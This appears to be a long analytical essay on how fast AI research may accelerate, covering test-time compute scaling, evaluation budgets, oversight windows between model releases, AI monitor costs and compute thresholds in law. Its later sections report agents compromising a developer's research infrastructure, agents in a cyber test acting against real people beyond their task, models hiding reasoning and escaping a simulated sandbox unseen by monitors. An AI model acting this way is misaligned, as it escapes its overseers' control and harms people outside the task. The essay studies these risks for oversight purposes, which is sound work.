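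The models also didn't come up with anything fundamentally new. In 540 of their submissions, every component already appeared in the published literature. The human experts didn't invent any new components either, and 72% of their submissions combined existing methods, so the lack of novelty may be due more to the 40-hour length of the projects than to a limit of AI.

Jaffe and Sherburn put the trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to see what it would imply for takeoff. The probability that better research judgement alone would keep progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these naive extrapolations. The calculation assumes that judgement improves as fast in frontier research as it does on small, quickly scored tasks.

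### Waiting for results

A developer cannot always get an answer sooner by using more chips. TasteVal allows one experiment at a time, so a researcher who is twice as efficient finishes in half the time on the same chip. With more chips, researchers could run more experiments at once, but they would still have to wait for one round of results before designing the next.

RL on long tasks has the same problem, because the model usually learns from an attempt only after it ends. Suppose a developer trains a model on research projects that last five days, as TasteVal attempts can. If the developer updates the model 200 times and waits for every attempt to finish before each update, training takes 1,000 days. Ten times as many chips would allow ten times as many attempts per update, which may help the model learn more, but training would still take 1,000 days.

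The developer can overlap the attempts. If it starts a new batch every twelve hours, it can update the model twice a day and finish in a little over 100 days. Each batch would come from a version of the model about ten updates old, and the model may learn less from an older version's attempts. The developer could also grade the work partway through, or train on shorter tasks and hope the skills carry over to longer ones.

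Faster AI shortens only the thinking part of a research task. If a task takes five days, including four days of waiting for an experiment, an AI that thinks ten times faster finishes in 4.1 days.

Waiting times also limit how short the rounds in the feedback loop can get. In the example with r at 1.5, the fifth round lasts three months, about as long as a large pretraining run can take. Later rounds could not be much shorter unless the developer applied its discoveries without pretraining a new model, for example through RL or distillation. But by the start of the fifth round, software would already be 64 times as efficient as at the beginning, so a three-month minimum would come too late to prevent a fast takeoff.

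### Figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

In *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of tokens a day at OpenAI's customer prices. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume for an H100, $600 would pay for the chip time of six TasteVal attempts.

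If an hour of agent work were as useful as an hour of human work, OpenAI would have 4.1 times its human labour, and Greenblatt's formula would give a 2.2-fold speed-up with fixed compute. That estimate is probably too high, because people still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

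The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. Agents may have helped, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown a great deal. The company calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

An episode in August suggests that OpenAI's researchers already have more experiments than their chips can run. New security rules cut the chips assigned to RL on the company's Astra models by 59% in a week, and RL on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. Researchers could hardly have switched so quickly without other experiments to run. This supports the objection that compute would bottleneck AI-driven research, although the replacement experiments may have been less valuable.

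Anthropic's public evidence starts with benchmarks such as CORE-Bench, in which an AI must reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. Reproducing a paper is a prerequisite for original research, but we can infer little from this result about how much faster Anthropic builds its own models.

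Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers track three things that bear more directly on the question: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how compute is allocated. Anthropic also plans to bring in outside evaluators with as much access as its own risk teams. Regular figures on compute would let the evaluators check Tadepalli's inference directly.

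Applying Anthropic's safety policy also requires separating the effects of labour and compute. By Cotra's summary, the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is met when capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause is plausibly automated research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic told prospective investors in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

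Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. She bases this on an assessment by METR, whose researchers interviewed staff and studied internal data over about eleven weeks, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). If Tadepalli is right that AI's direct share is under half, it is less clear that Anthropic meets the condition about the cause. But he also says Anthropic had a reason to add the compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive.

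### Reasons to doubt an explosion

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam argues that ideas get harder to find and that developers already need exponentially more resources to keep up the pace. If so, better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing. Naam still expects AI to improve far faster than almost any other technology, and says better data could change the estimate.

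Naam, writing on September 27, also saw no sign of runaway acceleration. Less than six weeks later, METR published its finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace. That weakens the argument from the lack of acceleration, but a single doubling, helped by an unknown amount of extra compute, is far from proof that the loop sustains itself. Three weeks after METR's assessment, Ege Erdil put the chance of an explosion before 2029 at about 20%, so the evidence has not persuaded every sceptic.

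In September, Patel (2026) asked three researchers what technical obstacle could leave the world without superintelligence in 2036 (*AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, said that people doing research get held up wherever the model is weakest, such as in judgement or in checking its own work. This limit would remain even if chips were free. It means that a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times more productive. For example, if coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher's output only doubles.

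Beren Millidge of Zyphra, which develops open models, thought it possible but unlikely that AI would master everything people put into a benchmark or training environment and still disappoint in real work. Millidge's reason was that RL already produces some broader abilities.

In a small test of this worry, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of TasteVal's problems, so the models had to work out for themselves how to measure progress, as researchers usually do. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. If the drops are real, hiding the score reduces both models' efficiency by a similar proportion, so AI would match experts at messier research later but would improve at the same rate.

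## How far extra thinking time can raise a finished model's ability

A developer that cannot wait five days for each training attempt could train a model on shorter tasks and then let the finished model work for longer. This helps only if the model keeps improving when it gets more compute per task than it used in training, which Tillman (2026) calls compute extrapolation in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for Forethought. Without it, longer thinking improves the model's answers only up to the most compute it used per task in training. The same applies if the extra compute goes to more agents working together instead of a longer chain of thought.

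### Ceiling and slope

Tillman measures extrapolation from N, the compute per task such that 99% of all training compute went to tasks that each used N or less. Measuring from the largest training task would let an outlier distort the result. If every task used 10^17 FLOP except one that used 10^21, the model can't have learned much from that one task, so an improvement at 10^21 FLOP should still count as extrapolation. The 99% rule treats it that way if there were at least 990,000 ordinary tasks.

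The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope, p, compares the gains beyond N with what the earlier trend would predict:

performance at C = f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)]

Here C is an amount of compute above N, and f is the curve that fits the model's performance below N.

Suppose a developer trains a model with up to N = 100,000 tokens per task. The model scores 20% with 1,000 tokens, 35% with 10,000 and 50% with 100,000, a gain of 15 points for each tenfold increase. If that trend continued, it would score 80% with 10 million tokens. If the gain beyond N were only half what the trend predicts (a slope of 0.5), it would score 50 + 0.5 × (80 − 50), or 65%.

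| Tokens per task | Slope 0 | Slope 0.5 | Slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 million | 50% | 57.5% | 65% |
| 10 million | 50% | 65% | 80% |

If the slope is 0.5 but the ceiling is 10 times N, the score stays at 57.5% however many more tokens the model gets.

### What early reasoning models lacked

OpenAI's curve for o1 showed that longer thinking helped, but not whether it helped beyond the lengths used in training. Tillman believes the gains did not extend past those lengths for either o1 or DeepSeek's R1. In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving open reasoning models up to 32,000 tokens on AIME problems, about one and a half to two times the models' training limits. Going from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens brought almost no gain.

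One cause is that RL rewards only attempts that finish within the training limit, so a model learns to stop by then. If it does continue, it is working from text unlike anything in its training, and it tends to repeat itself.

Extrapolation also depends on whether the model can check its own answers. Suppose each guess at a problem is wrong 90% of the time, but the model always recognises a right one. If the guesses are independent, ten all fail with probability 0.9^10, or 35%, so the model solves the problem 65% of the time. A model that can't distinguish right guesses from wrong ones still succeeds only 10% of the time. In Setlur and colleagues' experiments, a small model trained on a game of combining numbers to reach a target, where answers are easy to check, kept improving at 8 to 16 times its training limit. On long multiplication, which the model was poor at checking, 16 times the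 compute added at most two points. After training on multiplications that included checks, it extrapolated there too.

Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, got much further by changing how the model reasons. It reasons for a while, writes a summary of a paragraph or two, discards the reasoning and starts again from the summary. Each stretch of reasoning therefore stays as short as those in training, however long the whole process takes. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a limit of 16,000 tokens. Its score on a hard maths competition rose from 40% at that limit to nearly 70% at 512,000 tokens, 32 times as many. Earlier methods had usually stopped helping at three or four times the training limit. The model was trained only on maths, but longer thinking also improved its answers to science questions.

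For the leading commercial models, outsiders don't know N. Tillman believes developers began to master compute extrapolation only in the past year, and perhaps only in some domains. But a model that still improves at 50 million tokens may have trained on tasks of that length. This uncertainty matters for forecasting, because a developer whose models extrapolate can avoid very long training attempts. It matters less to someone testing a model for dangerous abilities, who needs to know what the model can do with a large token budget, regardless of how it learned to use one.

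### Where the curves flatten

The best independent tests come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They ran the models on five benchmarks and gave them far more tokens than usual. When an attempt became too long for the model to read, a summary replaced the earlier part. The model could submit up to 999 answers, and in half the attempts it learned whether each answer was right.

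The last column here divides the average gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget:

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Points gained | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
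| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench was small mostly because the budget increased only slightly, and all six models were still improving at the limit. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off earlier than the newer ones, most of which kept improving. However, that test used only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models. On HealthBench, every model leveled off within the usual limit, and models sometimes found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

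Feedback accounts for part of the gain. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when they learned whether their answers were right and 8.3 points when they didn't. People working on hard research questions seldom get such feedback, but a hacker can see immediately whether an attack has worked.

Extra tokens kept helping for longest in AISI's tests of hacking ability, where all ten models tried on its short cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. This seems fairly new. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, found that models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Many earlier models soon plateaued because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes.

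A larger token budget also lets a model finish longer tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the best models can complete, with 80% success, cyber tasks that take a human about 2 hours when limited to 2.5 million tokens, and 14 hours when limited to 50 million. For models released over the previous year, the trend in task length is also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, so testing with a small fixed budget understates both the current level of ability and the pace of progress.

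Some of this gain comes mainly from giving the agent enough tokens to finish a task, rather than from better reasoning. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task and billions for a week's work, so a low limit stops it before it can finish a long task. This is a case of what Redwood Research calls larger tasks using more compute.

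The longest runs so far come from MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR in which a model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt one in 14 hours for $251, work that would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* describes a run that cost $2,600, whereas similar benchmarks often stop at $1 to $10 per task. At that point every model still failed on the most complex programs. The original programs are public, so models may remember parts of them, although Epoch AI doubts that memory explains most of the successes.

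*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives the main evidence against open-ended gains. Across several benchmarks, scores flattened at some number of tokens for models from every half-year period, though that number has generally grown over time. The analysis averages the ten best models at each token budget, so different points on a curve can reflect different sets of models. It also relies heavily on question-and-answer tests, where an agent has fewer ways to check its work than in programming or hacking.

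### Heavy spending as an early warning

A developer or evaluator that spends 100 times the usual amount on running a model can see abilities that later models will offer at the usual price. With costs falling about tenfold a year, that gives roughly two years' notice.

Ruiloba Portilla's figures give another estimate of how large a future model such a test can preview. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models with a tenth of the training compute needed about 14 times as many tokens (1.6 million instead of 111,300). Ruiloba Portilla's own summary gives a higher exchange rate, about 25 times as many tokens. On these figures, 100 times more thinking would preview a model with 27 to 53 times the training compute. The low end is close to Ord's rule of thumb of 25. The test works only while the current model's performance is still rising with more thinking.

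AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network shows how short the notice can be. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the best single run reached step 22. That run gave good reason to expect a complete attack before long. Claude Mythos Preview completed one in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6 was released.

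An older model's results may sometimes give no warning of what a newer one can do. METR (2026) points out that new models can reach scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any price. McFadyen and colleagues likewise found that newer models improved more consistently by solving new tasks than by solving old ones with fewer tokens. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on AISI's hardest network, while both newer models succeeded in every completed run with their safeguards off. Counting Sol's successes would not have predicted that result, so evaluators need to record partial progress too.

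### What a small budget misses

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds on 5% of cyber tasks with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million. In AISI's tests, success rises roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the token budget. If this model followed such a line, it would reach 10% at about 3.8 million tokens. A developer whose safety policy required extra safeguards at 10% would therefore clear the model after a 2-million-token test, even though less than twice that budget would bring it to the threshold.

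A capability can therefore appear after release without any new training, because a customer spends more or because tokens become cheaper. The customer needs no special skill, since AISI obtained its gains on the network attack just by letting models run longer. A company that sells access can limit each customer's spending per task or add safeguards. It can do neither once it has published a model's weights, so an open-weight model needs a larger margin in its tests.

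### Choosing a budget and paying for it

Small token budgets are still useful for comparing models. AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens in one series of tests because recent models would otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. But deciding whether to release a model requires knowing how it performs across the full range of compute budgets. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at a 2026 machine-learning conference, Brown proposed that developers plot performance against compute and revise their safety policies to account for realistic heavy use.

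An evaluator can keep raising the budget until the curve is nearly flat. McFadyen and colleagues measure the remaining growth from the last doubling:

remaining growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2

They call growth weak if it is below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. If going from 25 to 50 million tokens adds 2 points, the growth rate is 6.6 points per tenfold increase, so the evaluator should keep raising the token budget.

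Irregular proposes tracking the cost per success instead, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose 20 attempts at $2 each produce one success, 20 at $10 produce eight, and 20 at $40 produce ten. The cost per success falls from $40 to $25, then rises to $80. A criminal attacking many small firms would choose the $10 budget, so an evaluator concerned with that threat could sensibly stop there. A government targeting one particular network would be willing to pay $80 per success. For the most serious dangers, the evaluator should therefore budget for the richest plausible attacker, even where each extra success is expensive.

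Cyber tests of this kind are affordable. In AISI's study with Irregular, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of AISI's 71 short cyber tasks would cost $3,550 per model. Tests of week-long work cost far more. For its MirrorCode leaderboard, Epoch AI runs 30 tasks three times each, with up to 10 billion tokens per attempt. If all 90 attempts cost as much as the $2,600 run, the total would be $234,000.

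A non-profit could not pay that for every new model, but a leading developer easily could. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of a developer's compute, with 64% going to capabilities research and 4% to other research, such as safety. If such a developer spent $10 billion a year on compute, the 4% would come to $400 million. It would be sensible for the developer to supply the compute and an outside evaluator to set the budget, because a developer that sets its own budget can choose one at which its model looks safe.

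Evaluators can also spend less on testing. AISI has released a tool called optstop, which stops testing where the results are already precise and continues where they are uncertain. It is also working on ways to forecast the results of runs with high token limits from runs with lower ones. Such forecasts are hardest for the tasks that matter most. About 8% of AISI's cyber tasks were first solved only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, so runs with lower limits would have recorded only failures on them. More money also can't do much to speed up a single long attempt, and the 19-day MirrorCode run would have used up most of a three-week testing period.

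## How long people have to examine each generation

An ability that starts out 100 times too expensive takes roughly two years to become affordable. In 2026, a stronger model usually arrived within a few months, so the time people had to examine each one depended on the interval between models, not on how long costs took to fall.

### The models of 2026

机器之心 lists scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index, for models released in 2026 and for three that Anthropic had kept to itself as of early December. The scores are in brackets:

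| Month | OpenAI, released | Anthropic, released | Anthropic, internal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | | Mythos Preview | |
| June | | Fable 5 (169.9) | |
| August | | Fable 5.1 (174.6) | Unnamed model (175.8) |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5 (177.4) | Unnamed model (181.8) |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra (176.4) | Fable 5.2 (179.4) | Unnamed model (186.3) |

OpenAI also had a stronger unreleased model in November, but Anthropic had no score for it. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and GPT-6.2 Astra as OpenAI sells it, so the gap between the two companies may be smaller than it looks.

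Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 and Fable 5.2 on November 9. Over that period, it replaced its best public model three times, or once every 51 days on average. OpenAI took two to three months to get from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

These steps are small compared with some earlier ones. o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o, while Anthropic's three replacements together added 9.5 points. At the pace of those replacements, a gain of 15.5 points would take about eight months. Anthropic's internal models improved faster, by 10.5 points between August and November, and at their pace the same gain would take three to six months.

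Testers have seven weeks or eight months, depending on how much of their work carries over from one model to the next. If a new model differs little from the last, they can repeat a few tests and keep the rest of their conclusions. But even a small step between models can greatly change one ability. For example, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on AISI's hardest simulated network after GPT-5.6 Sol had failed.

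Thorough outside assessments often take longer than 51 days. METR's assessment of Anthropic drew on about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, according to Chan and Huamani. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 four days after METR published its conclusions. The release did not make them out of date, because they were about the company's pace, but it would have made a safety assessment of a single model out of date.

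AISI tests some models before release, as it did with Mythos 5.2, but its public results can come much later. It published GPT-6 Astra's results on its hardest network 89 days after OpenAI released the model, when OpenAI was already selling GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI may have shared these results with OpenAI privately long before that.

Testers can also lose weeks to problems of their own. In one of AISI's cyber tests, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, well outside their task. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI stopped its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. AISI announced the incident in August and resumed most of the work around October 1. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between those dates.

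### Internal use before release

Developers use new models before anyone else can. In March, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff about Mythos Preview, which it released in April. The median respondent estimated that the model let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Anthropic's internal model from August had almost the same pretraining loss as Fable 5.2. If it was an early version of Fable 5.2, Anthropic had it for 10 to 14 weeks before the release. The September model was at least nine weeks old by December 5, and no released Claude model had yet matched its score. 机器之心 reports that the November model is the strongest one Anthropic's staff use.

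These weeks are extra time to test a model before customers can misuse it. They help much less if the danger is that the model will sabotage research or break out of the developer's systems, because it can do that as soon as staff start using it. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development. OpenAI had discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

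Staff may also use the new model to build its successor before outsiders can examine it, which shortens the next window. For dangers inside the company, the useful window is the time between finishing a model and giving it to staff. The dates in the table don't show how long that is, and it could be close to zero.

### How much people can read

Reasoning models leave overseers a written record of their work, but it is very long. A person who reads 250 words a minute gets through 15,000 words, or about 20,000 tokens, in an hour. At that rate, a million-token record takes 50 hours to read. The 50-million-token limit in AISI's cyber tests would allow a record that takes 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

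A model writing 100 tokens a second produces 360,000 an hour, which would take a person 18 hours to read. OpenAI's agents work 3.1 workdays for every human workday. If they spent half that time writing at 100 tokens a second, each researcher's agents would produce about 4.5 million tokens a day, which would take the researcher 28 working days to read. Some researchers would be much further behind, since The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that daily token use is about $600 at the median and more than $7,000 at the 90th percentile.

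People can read a sample instead, which works well for finding behavior that a model repeats often. Suppose a model cheats in 300 of its records, and a reviewer reads a random 1% of all the records. The chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If the model does something dangerous only once, the chance of seeing it is 1%.

Asking a person to approve each action beforehand doesn't solve this. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Unless, reports that 1,053 paid testers in a trial of Anthropic's coding tool approved 97% of the requests they saw. Human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89%. Trained reviewers might do better than these testers, who were trying to get their own work done, but they would face the same number of requests.

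### What AI monitors cost

Developers therefore have other AI models do most of the reading. A monitor reads the agent's actions, its chain of thought or both, and can block an action or ask a person to look at it. We can estimate its cost as a share of what the agent's own writing costs:

monitoring share = k × (r × n + w)

Here k is the monitor's price per token relative to the agent's, r is the cost of reading a token relative to writing one, n is how many times the monitor reads each token, and w is the number of tokens it writes for each token in the record.

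Suppose the monitor costs as much per token as the agent, and reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one. If the monitor reads the whole record once and writes one token for every 20 it reads, monitoring costs 0.2 + 0.05, or 25%, of what it cost to write the record.

| What the monitor reads | Monitor costs the same per token | Monitor costs a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record, once | 25% | 2.5% |
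| Whole record, four times | 85% | 8.5% |
| Only the actions, if they are a tenth of the record | 2.5% | 0.25% |

A monitor may need to reread earlier text because an action can look harmless until one knows what came before it. The shares in the table are somewhat too high as fractions of the total cost, because they leave out the cost of the agent reading files and its own earlier work.

The Next Web puts OpenAI's compute overhead for safety monitoring at 20%, which is within this range. If the overhead applied to all of a company's computing, the same chips would do about 17% less other work. At Ord's early estimate of 12-fold yearly growth in effective compute, the company would make up that loss in less than four weeks, so monitoring at this level would barely slow a takeoff.

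Longer reasoning doesn't raise monitoring's share of compute either, because a model that writes 100 times as much needs 100 times as much monitoring. But it does create more work for people. If a monitor checks a 50-million-token run in steps of 1,000 tokens and wrongly flags one step in 1,000, people have 50 false alarms to investigate. At ten minutes each, that takes more than eight hours. A developer could set the monitor to raise fewer alarms, but it would then miss more real problems.

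A monitor that uses little compute may also be too weak to interpret what a stronger agent is doing. Using the newest model as the monitor avoids this problem, but nobody will have fully examined that model yet.

### What Anthropic measures

In September, Anthropic published a snapshot of its own figures for the measures it wants developers to track, including how well it can oversee AI agents on its systems and intervene in what they do. The outside evaluators it plans to bring in would monitor these figures, verify its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic expects the figures to change if companies agree to slow down.

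Anthropic's earlier figures on code indicate how much there is to oversee. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and in the second quarter the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If an engineer used to spend a tenth of the day reviewing code, reviewing eight times as much at the same speed would take four fifths of the day. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it.

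Anthropic now also has Claude review every proposed change. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. This is an improvement, since the checks in place at the time had missed all of those bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed the other two thirds.

Anthropic also reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often. This could be because Claude is making fewer mistakes or because people are checking its work less closely than before. One way to tell is to plant mistakes and count how many the reviewers find.

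### Whether the record stays informative

All of this assumes the record shows what the model is doing. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI warned in May that monitorability was likely to decline. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

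One of those properties is that models need to write their reasoning down to solve hard problems. AISI gave models maths problems without letting them write any working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models AISI tested had only solved problems that would take about six. Both figures are estimates of difficulty. A model that can do 40 minutes of maths without writing anything down may not be able to do 40 minutes of planning that way, though a person needs much less time than that to decide to skip a safety check.

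AISI also told models to leave particular things out of their written reasoning, and recent models did this better than earlier ones. They still had trouble doing it consistently when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. Long, compute-heavy reasoning therefore has an advantage for oversight, because it gives a model more chances to slip. AISI gave explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models leave things out unprompted.

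In another test, recent models were better at escaping a weakly protected simulated sandbox without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions, but the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. Monitoring only actions takes the least compute, but these results are a reason to spend more on a monitor that also reads the reasoning, as long as the reasoning remains informative.

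AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers only some of the ways to oversee a model. People can also interview the model, test its behaviour and use tools to examine its internal activity, and not all of these methods depend on the chain of thought. AISI doesn't think they can yet fully replace monitoring the chain of thought.

### Cheaper gains may be harder to oversee

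How a developer improves a model affects how much of its reasoning people can read. A model that gets its ability from long thinking has to write that thinking down. Better pretraining lets a model do more reasoning within each token, so it can reach the same answer with less written reasoning.

Suppose one model writes 50,000 tokens to solve a problem and its successor writes 500. If tokens cost the same for both, the successor is 100 times cheaper. A person can read what the successor wrote in a minute and a half instead of two and a half hours, but most of the steps they would want to check may be missing.

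*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2026) found that models' ability to reason without writing out their steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase dates the recent improvement in OpenAI's pretraining to GPT-5.3. If unwritten reasoning has kept tracking pretraining loss since then, it has probably grown much faster in 2026 than in the previous three years. GPT-6 Astra's result on AISI's maths problems is consistent with this, though it is only one model.

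This reverses part of the argument for a slow takeoff. Ord expected expensive reasoning to give people more time, and the LessWrong post that reached similar conclusions listed readable reasoning as a second advantage. People could lose both advantages if developers now get more of their gains from pretraining and better algorithms, because models would become cheaper sooner and their records would contain less reasoning.

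This may not happen every time. A developer can also make reasoning use less compute by removing repetition and dead ends, which may make oversight only slightly harder. Even a model with excellent pretraining probably has to write out a lot of reasoning to do a job that would take a person a week.

Kaplan accepts that stronger pretrained models may hide more of their reasoning but, as 机器之心 reports, points out that the models developers use as monitors get stronger too. A stronger monitor helps if it can infer what the agent is trying to do from its actions, but it can't help with reasoning that left no trace in the actions or the text.

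Pachocki gives two further reasons to expect models' written reasoning to become a less reliable record. First, OpenAI has relied on leaving the chain of thought unsupervised in training, so that models have no incentive to hide anything there, but reasoning now blends with messages to users and other agents, which OpenAI has to supervise. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. According to The Next Web, Pachocki thinks that developers' confidence in monitoring will increasingly determine how fast AI progresses. If so, a developer that can no longer read its models' reasoning would have to slow down or proceed with less assurance.

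### Pauses at OpenAI and a delay at Anthropic

OpenAI has twice stopped work on its best models in 2026. In one case, it shut down the service that runs code during training on July 20, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It brought the service back with new restrictions, and RL on its newest models stopped for two weeks. The pause gave OpenAI's staff more time to examine them, but outsiders could not plan around it because OpenAI announced it on August 18, about two weeks after it ended, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026).

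The other pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. If the pause delayed GPT-6.2 Astra by the full 11 days, it lengthened the interval since GPT-6 Astra by between a seventh and a quarter. But because evaluation stopped too, staff could use the time to repair the containment but not to test the models.

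The changes that came out of this 11-day pause may matter more than the pause itself. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds, enough time for an agent writing 100 tokens a second to produce 3,500 tokens. The company also reviews each model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. The first review means that models get some examination before internal use, which outsiders can't see from the release dates.

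A pause on one model doesn't stop a company's other research. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, most of the freed chips went to other models. People had more time to examine Astra, but work on the other models could still bring its successor closer.

Anthropic is trying a delay at an earlier stage. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and put more effort into alignment and protecting its model weights. Six weeks is nearly the average interval between its recent public models. The postponement won't necessarily delay the next release, because Anthropic already uses a stronger model internally and can keep improving it with RL, much as it improved on Fable 5 in August with almost no change in pretraining loss. The extra six weeks will probably come later, when the postponed model would have been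 ready.

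## Which limits on AI development could lengthen that time

Postponing a pretraining run gains little time if a company can keep improving its models in other ways. Other proposed limits have the same weakness. Each depends on an assumption about where progress comes from, and if that assumption is wrong, developers can comply and still advance almost as fast as before.

### Thresholds on training compute

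Existing laws use training compute to decide which models face extra requirements. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Its developer must then test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, including RL and other later training, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. These laws give people more information to use during the oversight window, but they don't lengthen it, because developers can still train models above the thresholds.

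Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so they fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. Vladimir Nesov guesses that at least one of Anthropic's models exceeded that threshold, in which case the company would still have duties as a frontier developer. The EU's lower threshold covers more models, including any trained with as much compute as GPT-4.

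The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence until it is safe, has proposed an international agreement with much stricter thresholds. Ruiloba Portilla examined them in August 2026 as part of a MIRI fellowship:

| Threshold | Rule above it | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Developers must declare the training run, get approval and accept oversight | GPT-3 took about 30 times as much |
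| 10^23 FLOP of training after pretraining | Prohibited | The RL for DeepSeek's R1 took about 6 times as much |
| 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | GPT-4 took about 20 times as much |

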